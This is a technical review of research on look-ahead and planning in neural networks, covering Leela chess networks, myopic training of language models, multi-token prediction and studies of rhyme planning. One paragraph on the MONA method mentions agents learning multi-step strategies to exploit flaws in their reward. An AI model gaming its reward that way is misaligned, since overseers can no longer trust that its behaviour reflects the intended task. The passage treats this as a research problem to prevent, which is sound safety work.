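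Other heads seem to carry information about what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose entries follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move put a rook on h4, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the rook's starting square. The network could still represent the rook's move but would have trouble working out its consequences. This kind of edit lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with solutions longer than three moves.

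Blocking the heads of other piece types had little effect, as did blocking information from a random square. The test with other piece types is particularly useful because, if h4 were simply an important square, blocking knight and bishop heads there might also have had a large effect.

All these effects are weaker when the first two moves land on different squares. For L12H12, the result reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than zeroing the one that links the two moves. This head's role in look-ahead may therefore be largely specific to sacrifices.

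### A probe for the third move

To test whether the network represents the third move itself, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find its target square from the activations. The probe gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c

where h_y is the list of activations at square y, h_1 is the list at the first move's target, and U, V and c are learned. The square with the highest score is the prediction. On puzzles held out from training, accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

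The probe has about 49,000 weights, with 32 rows and 768 columns in each matrix, compared with 160 for the Sokoban probe. But the result on the random copy shows that the probe's larger size cannot explain most of its accuracy on the trained network.

The 77-point gap reflects everything Leela has learned about chess that helps the probe. For example, Leela might mark weak squares around the enemy king, which would help a probe even without look-ahead. Probing another trained network would be a better test for look-ahead. Little Demon 2 was available, but Jenner and colleagues don't report probing it.

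The 92% figure also applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a nearly forced line. In ordinary positions, where the opponent often has several reasonable replies, the third move would be much harder to predict.

### What the gap in strength selects

Selecting puzzles with a weaker network removes many positions that simple rules can solve. This selection is reasonable for showing that Leela sometimes looks ahead, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it always does.

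But this selection counts a puzzle as needing look-ahead whenever Leela solves it and Little Demon 2 fails. Leela may succeed because it looks ahead, or because it can store many more tactical patterns and its attention heads can connect distant squares in a single layer. The medium Sokoban levels, selected because a small agent failed them, have the same problem. There is also no evidence that Little Demon 2 never looks ahead.

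This problem is less serious for the patching and attention results than it may seem. The filter uses only the two networks' move probabilities, and Jenner and colleagues did not adjust its thresholds based on their experiments. The effects also concentrate on the third move's target square, which we would have little reason to expect if Leela solved the puzzles with patterns unrelated to the later moves.

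An alternative that is harder to rule out is that Leela has learned patterns that include the later move, such as "a knight sacrifice on g6 works if the rook can reach h4". To apply this rule, the network would need information about h4 and might carry it to g6. This would still count as look-ahead, but the network would not work out a new line from the rules of chess, so it might fail on unfamiliar combinations of moves.

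Repeating the experiments on puzzles that Little Demon 2 solves could show what the filter selects. If the third-move square mattered just as much there, the filter would not be selecting for look-ahead. Another option is to sort the puzzles by their Lichess difficulty ratings. Jenner and colleagues considered these ratings but preferred the weaker network, because people and networks may find different puzzles difficult.

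### Longer lines

Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves of a solution, which are the player's third and fourth. The extended analysis used the original puzzles and about 2,200 new ones with seven-move solutions, grouped by which moves land on the same square.

The effect of patching the third move's target depended heavily on the group. It was largest when the first two moves shared a square, as in a sacrifice, smaller when all three squares differed, and smallest when the third move landed where the opponent had just moved. Cruz found the same order for the fifth move when looking at the third, fourth and fifth moves. This suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms at different distances, which would be simpler than having a separate rule for each line.

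The seventh move seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Patching that move's square had only a small effect, and a probe for the move did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. This could be because Leela has only 15 layers in which to connect the moves. Long forced lines may also be too rare in training for the network to learn much about them.

The causal evidence does not extend to the opponent's moves. Probes located the squares of the second and fourth moves with high accuracy, but patching these squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's moves. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square misses, or it may represent the opponent's moves without using them. Jenner and colleagues also suggest that patching has no effect for the second move because removing the opponent's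 best reply does not make the player's first move any worse.

### Alternative lines

To test whether Leela represents more than one line, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions with two promising first moves. Leela had to give each first move at least 30% probability and the moves that followed at least 70%. The two lines had to use different squares, and the puzzles had to be hard for the weaker network. Only 609 puzzles qualified, and Cruz plots results for groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

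Patching the target square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Leela's choice therefore seems to depend on later moves in both lines.

This does not show that the network searches. The probabilities of all moves add up to one, so anything that weakens one first move makes the others more likely. The network could build support for each line separately and compare only the final scores. L12H12 fits this explanation, because it appears to carry information within each line and not between lines.

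Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Researchers could test whether the scores reflect predicted outcomes, as search would require, by editing the representation of a line's final position to make the position better or worse and checking whether the first move's score changes accordingly.

### Correct solutions that the final layers override

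Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. To find out what happens in the puzzles it fails, Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that reads out the network's preferred move at each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero.

Cutting the network short in this way also produces weaker players. The first 12 layers reach an Elo rating of 1117, the first 14 reach 1670, and the complete network reaches 2268. Strength therefore rises most over the last few layers, around where L12H12 carries information back from the third move. This is suggestive, but the shortened networks are imperfect comparisons because Leela was never trained to choose moves from its middle layers. Part of their weakness may come from reading out an unfinished calculation.

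In many puzzles that Leela failed, the correct first move was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 using the same kind of filter as Jenner and colleagues, and they also required Leela to find the rest of the solution when given the correct first move.

They then repeated the three analyses. Patching the third move's target square again had a large effect, and L12H12 again carried information from that square to the first move's target. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability and so had less room to fall.

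| Measure | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best accuracy of third-move probe | 90% | 79% |
| Leela's estimated chance of winning | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| The same estimate after the correct move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test.

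This does not yet show that look-ahead produced the correct move in the middle layers. Over three quarters of the solutions begin with a check or a capture, and the earlier layers tend to favour aggressive moves, so they could choose some correct moves without looking ahead.

In a further experiment, the researchers examined this in 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. When they cut the single connection in L12H12, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Also cutting a similar connection in another head raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because information about the third move could also travel by other routes. Look-ahead therefore contributed to the correct intermediate answer in a substantial share of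 the puzzles, though perhaps not in all.

### Why Leela rejects these solutions

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and Leela ends up choosing a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues propose that its late layers have a bias toward safe play that helps in ordinary games but is wrong in these positions.

They tested this by shifting the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had computed the shift's direction from ordinary positions and chosen its strength on a different set of puzzles, so they did not fit the shift to the forgotten ones.

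With the shift, Leela solved 519 more of the 10,000 puzzles in that other set, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. More aggressive play evidently helps with puzzles in general, so not all of the 71.7% should count as solutions that look-ahead had already found.

In forgotten puzzles, Leela represents the winning line and gives the line's first move some support, but it does not evaluate the position as won. Before the correct move, its value output, which estimates the result of the game, gives an average 21.6% chance of winning and 36.3% chance of losing. It would therefore also be too strong to say that Leela has fully solved these puzzles internally.

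The training target does not explain the failures. Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that generates Leela's training targets, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the correct move.

### Failure as a sign that look-ahead is absent

If Leela can look ahead along the correct line and still choose another move, its failure on a puzzle is weak evidence that it did not look ahead. The same is true of comparison networks that researchers presume not to plan because they play badly. Little Demon 2 may fail some puzzles because it does not look ahead and others because it gives too much weight to other considerations. None of these studies examined its activations to determine which.

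Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, some of which were narrower or had fewer layers. They did not repeat the look-ahead experiments on those networks, so it is unclear whether look-ahead produced the intermediate solutions there too.

A network's failure may still be informative when no layer shows any sign of the solution. Sandmann and colleagues report no look-ahead analysis for such puzzles. Comparing them with solved and forgotten puzzles would help show whether the third-move square's importance depends on the network finding the line, or whether that square matters in almost any tactical position.

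### Features and candidate moves in BT4

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines BT4, a newer and wider Leela network that also has 15 layers. The researchers replace each layer's calculations with features, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". Only 30 features are active on each square at a time. The researchers then switch features off to see how they affect one another and the probability of a move. This produces a map of the features that support each candidate move.

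In the main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8%. Some of its features do represent that a white bishop protects the queen on h7, and suppressing them reduces the checkmating move's probability to 0.7%. Another feature indicates which squares a black rook defends. When the researchers copied it to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability fell to 9.3%.

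Removing White's own pawn on g2, which seems unrelated to the checkmate, raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. The paper attributes the error to too much emphasis on defence, similar to Sandmann and colleagues' explanation for forgotten puzzles. This is only one position, but it is another example of a network missing a win even though it has the information needed to find it.

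The paper also compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves in many positions. The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, whereas two random sets would share fewer than one. The features supporting a move influenced each other more than they influenced those supporting the other move.

BT4 therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel. Some separation is expected, however, because each move's score depends on the final activations at only two squares. The result doesn't show that BT4 follows each candidate several moves into the future, and many of the features in the main example describe attacks and defences on the current board. In one additional example, the analysis recovers the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues reported and traces more of the computation behind it.

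The study's baseline for overlap was a random selection of features from BT4. It did not use a comparison network, so it cannot show whether a weaker network would assess moves the same way.

### Controls within one network and between networks

The most convincing controls in the Leela studies compare parts of the same network. Like the Sokoban interventions, they hold capacity, training and skill fixed, so Leela's strength alone cannot explain why patching h4 has a larger effect than patching other squares.

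These controls support a claim about look-ahead better than one about search, because a network could pass all of them while following only one line of moves.

A random square is a weak control because most squares have little to do with the tactic. A better control would be a square that looks as important as the one being tested but plays no part in the solution, such as another square from which the rook could give check. Blocking attention heads for the wrong piece type comes closer to this standard.

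Comparisons between networks instead address whether look-ahead explains why Leela is stronger. Comparing Leela with Little Demon 2 cannot settle this because the two differ in architecture and size as well as strength. The smaller Leela transformers would be closer matches. Researchers could measure the third-move effect in each and test whether it predicts success on hard puzzles better than general playing strength does. They could also compare Leela with the transformers trained on Stockfish's evaluations, which are nearly equal in strength. None of these networks is known to lack look-ahead, so the comparisons could show how look-ahead varies between networks but not what Leela's results would be without it.

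Comparing different positions in the same network may be more practical. Leela's weights stay fixed, and researchers choose positions that differ in whether they require a long calculation and whether Leela finds the answer. The main difficulty is that when Leela fails, it may be looking ahead along a wrong line, so testing only the squares of the official solution could miss that look-ahead. Researchers could instead play Leela's chosen move, let the network choose the next two moves, and test the squares of that continuation.

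## Language models trained without credit for later tokens

Researchers can also build a comparison network by training the same architecture twice on the same text and changing only what the training rewards. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) did this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Training did not reward their comparison models for preparing for later words in a text.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

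A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. A transformer computes activations at every position, and later positions can access them through attention. These activations often contain information about text the model has not yet written. For example, *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used probes on a model's activations at the prompt to predict how long its answer would be and which multiple-choice option it would end with.

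Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for such findings. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes something now because it will help predict later tokens, even if it doesn't help predict the next one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the computation that helps most with the next token also happens to help with later ones.

Suppose a model reading a detective story represents who the murderer is long before the name appears. It may do so because the name will come up later, or because a guilty character behaves differently in the next sentence. A probe would find the murderer's name in both cases, so probing can't distinguish between the two explanations.

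### How myopic training works

The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the total loss. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as position i uses them, the gradient is

Σ_i ∂ℓ_i/∂θ_i + Σ_i Σ_{j>i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

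The terms in the single sum improve each position's own prediction. The terms in the double sum encourage pre-caching by changing what position i computes so that later positions predict better. Myopic training leaves out the double sum.

1. The model processes the text as usual, with each position reading the activations of earlier ones.
2. Training computes the loss at every position.
3. When training traces the loss at position j back through the network, it treats the activations from earlier positions as fixed numbers. The loss can change how position j reads those activations, but not how the earlier positions computed them.
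4. Training adds up the remaining gradients and updates the weights, which all positions share.

The difference in loss between the two models is the myopia gap:

myopia gap = loss of the myopic model − loss of the ordinary model

A gap near zero would mean that breadcrumbs are enough, since a model can then do just as well without preparing anything for later.

### A task that requires preparation

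Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a task in which preparation should clearly help. At each position n, a small transformer receives a random number x_n and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is x_n. If it is on, the correct output is

sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})

The two-layer transformer can compute sin(10x_n) at every position in the first layer and add up the ten earlier values in the second, but sin(10x_n) is not useful at position n itself. A model that has not computed these values in advance has to compute all ten sines in one layer.

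| Model | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The table gives the loss divided by p. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing about the sums. When p is 0.01, there is a 90% chance that no later position will use a given sine, yet the ordinary model did far better than the myopic one. Probes found sin(10x_n) in the ordinary models' activations after the first layer, as expected if the models pre-cache.

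This shows that transformers can learn to pre-cache, but it doesn't show that they learn to plan, because sin(10x_n) is an intermediate result and not a future output of the model.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model design, on 4.6 million natural-language passages of up to 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
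| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the present, reading the ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| Unable to read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the ordinary model typically gave the correct token about 13% more probability than the myopic model did. Reading earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got 94% of that benefit. At this size, most of what GPT-2 gains from earlier text comes from breadcrumbs.

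A model could do a lot of pre-caching and still show a small gap. If it used much of its computation for later tokens, its next-token predictions would get worse, and this might nearly cancel the benefit to later predictions. The third model in the table tests for this because it can use all its computation to predict the next token, while the ordinary model supplies the earlier activations. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so ordinary GPT-2 gives up little next-token accuracy to prepare for later tokens.

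They then looked at Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward, and they concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion.

This trend is less secure than the GPT-2 result because the larger models were not trained from scratch, which would have taken too much data. Instead, both versions of each Pythia model started from the same ordinary, fully trained checkpoint and trained on another 10 million short passages. The myopic versions therefore began with whatever pre-caching the checkpoint had learned. The gap is too small if some of that pre-caching survived, or too large if myopic training broke it without leaving enough time to learn a substitute.

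The largest model received eight times as many weight updates as the smallest, at a fifth of the learning rate, so the amount of disruption may also have varied with size.

Multiplication gave a larger effect. When both numbers had five digits, the myopic GPT-2 got 39% of the products right. Padding the numbers with zeros to ten digits reduced this to 5%, while the ordinary model got 99% right with the same padding. The ordinary model apparently calculates at the positions of the zeros. Myopic training doesn't reward this, because predicting another zero is easy. The longer input may also make it harder for the myopic model to find the relevant digits.

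### A repetition and a third explanation

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) reused myopic training in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They trained four-layer models on simple children's stories with ten different random seeds. The myopic models averaged a loss of 3.29, and the ordinary ones averaged 2.53. This gap of 0.76 is six times the gap for GPT-2, although these models are much smaller.

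The two studies differ in data and length of training, and may also differ in method. Wu and colleagues let the loss at later positions train the weights that turn earlier activations into the keys and values used by attention. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient at the keys and values themselves, which would prevent later positions from training those weights. A model trained this way may be bad at retrieving earlier information of any kind, which would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to pre-caching.

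In another of their tasks, the model reads ten random tokens and must then output the token that most often followed "A". Recording at each of the ten positions whether the previous token was "A" helps with this answer but not with predicting the next random token. Ordinary models got 99% of the first answers right and myopic ones 76%. The myopic models failed to record information about past tokens, so a large myopia gap may come from losing such records, even if the ordinary models don't plan.

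Rofin and colleagues identified a third reason why a model might compute something before it is needed, which they call circuit sharing. All positions use the same weights. If a feature helps at position 50, training will adjust the weights to compute it there, and the same weights may then compute it at position 10. Myopic training does not prevent this, so a myopic model with shared weights can still carry information that is useful later. To remove circuit sharing, the researchers used separate weights for the early and late parts of a text. In their two simplest tasks, features that were useful only later were hardest to decode from models with both separate weights and myopic training.

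Researchers switched off individual features in Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, and measured how much this affected later predictions compared with the next-token prediction. Features with mostly later effects contributed less to a linear prediction of upcoming tokens than features with mostly immediate effects. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, which seems overstated. A feature that records that the previous token was "A" is pre-caching, but it would not help a linear probe predict a particular future token.

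### Giving each job its own activations

If preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the next one, a model should improve when the two tasks no longer share activations. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding an extra position after every token. The extra position makes the prediction and can be read only by positions shortly after it, while the original position stores information for the rest of the text.

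The change lowered the loss at all five sizes Monea and colleagues trained, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.7 billion. They point out that the gain grows with scale, which would fit the Pythia trend. They also trained a control with the same extra positions and the same amount of computation, but in which the extra position does both jobs. The separated model beat this control by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size, with no upward trend, so the part of the gain that grows with scale seems to come from the extra computation.

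GPT-2 improved by about the same amount, 0.02, when it could ignore later tokens. The experiments are too different for the match to mean much, but both suggest that the two jobs compete only slightly.

### Adding credit for later tokens

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the objective in the opposite direction. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, they trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once. The extra predictions are used only in training, and when tested, the models write one token at a time, as ordinary ones do.

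In one task, two paths leave a starting point and one of them leads to a target. The model receives a list of the links and must write out the correct path. Only the first step is difficult, because after that the model can follow the links. Ordinary models solved 50% of the problems, the rate expected from guessing the first step, however much data they had. Models that also predicted one extra token solved 100% after training on 500,000 examples.

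The ordinary models failed even though nothing blocked their gradients. During training, a model is given the correct path so far when it predicts each next point, so it can learn to follow the last link without working out the path in advance. Ordinary training allows a model to learn to prepare for later tokens, but doing so may not improve its predictions on the training data.

These ordinary models are unusually good comparison networks for this one task because they do no better than chance at the only step that requires look-ahead. In a two-layer version, Huang and colleagues found that the model with the extra prediction first attends to the target and then traces a link backward from it, while the ordinary model does not show this pattern. This backward tracing is look-ahead but not search, because the model does not have to evaluate the other path.

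The advantage varies widely between tasks. Predicting seven tokens at once raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on a logic puzzle that asks for true or false values satisfying a set of conditions, but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on an arithmetic puzzle. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan et al., 2026) gave larger models an additional output trained to predict a summary of the text that follows. This improved results in mathematics, reasoning and coding at 3 and 8 billion parameters.

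### Whether a myopic model can still plan

A myopic model and its ordinary counterpart have the same number of parameters, the same serial depth and the same access to earlier text. Comparing them therefore avoids most of the differences that weaken comparisons between a DRC and a ResNet. However, the myopic model may still plan.

Myopic training removes the incentive to help later tokens, but predicting the next token may itself require looking ahead. The post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of predicting the next move in a chess game. Leela's policy network appears to look ahead even though its activations cannot help with later predictions. A myopic language model could do the same at a single token position.

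A similar problem affects myopic training in reinforcement learning. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that rewards an agent for each action's immediate result, plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The aim is to stop agents from learning multi-step strategies for exploiting flaws in their reward. An agent trained this way has no incentive to discover such strategies by trial and error, but it can still learn far-sighted behaviour from the overseer's judgments, so it would be a poor choice of non-planner.

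The two models also unavoidably differ in skill, since the method measures the difference in their performance. This is fine for estimating how much the blocked gradients contribute, but it is a problem if researchers use the myopic model as a baseline for a signature of planning, because skill can affect the signature too. They could instead compare the myopic GPT-2 with an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary one that also had a loss of 3.40, though the two would then differ in length of training.

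### Evidence from rhymes

Most recent work on planning in language models intervenes on models after training, often while they write rhyming couplets, and does not change the training itself. A model that chooses the rhyming word before starting the second line has prepared for a token several words ahead.

The results conflict, especially for small models.

- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, based on edits that steer a model toward a different rhyme.
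- Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could decode the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in three model families, more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced the activations there, only the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, turned out to rely on them.
- *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no sign of a planned rhyme at the line break in open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, which seem to choose the rhyme only when they write it.

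The type of edit may explain part of the disagreement. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, researchers multiplied the features for a new rhyme by seven, which changed the rhyme in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Such a strong edit shows that a model can use a feature, but not that it normally does. The edits also did not lead the models to write a line that builds up to the new rhyme. A model that stores a rhyme without adapting the words before it has prepared for a later token, but it does not meet the paper's standard for planning or the similar one in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025).

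*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models keep information about correct continuations they do not use. This is compatible with search, but it does not show that models compare plans, because a model can store alternatives without evaluating them.

None of these rhyme studies includes a myopic model, so they cannot show whether training taught the model to store the rhyme for later use or whether the rhyme appears early through circuit sharing. Applying the same edits to an ordinary and a myopic model would help distinguish these explanations. This would be expensive because the clearest effects appear in models with at least 8 billion parameters, and no one appears to have trained a myopic model of that size from scratch.
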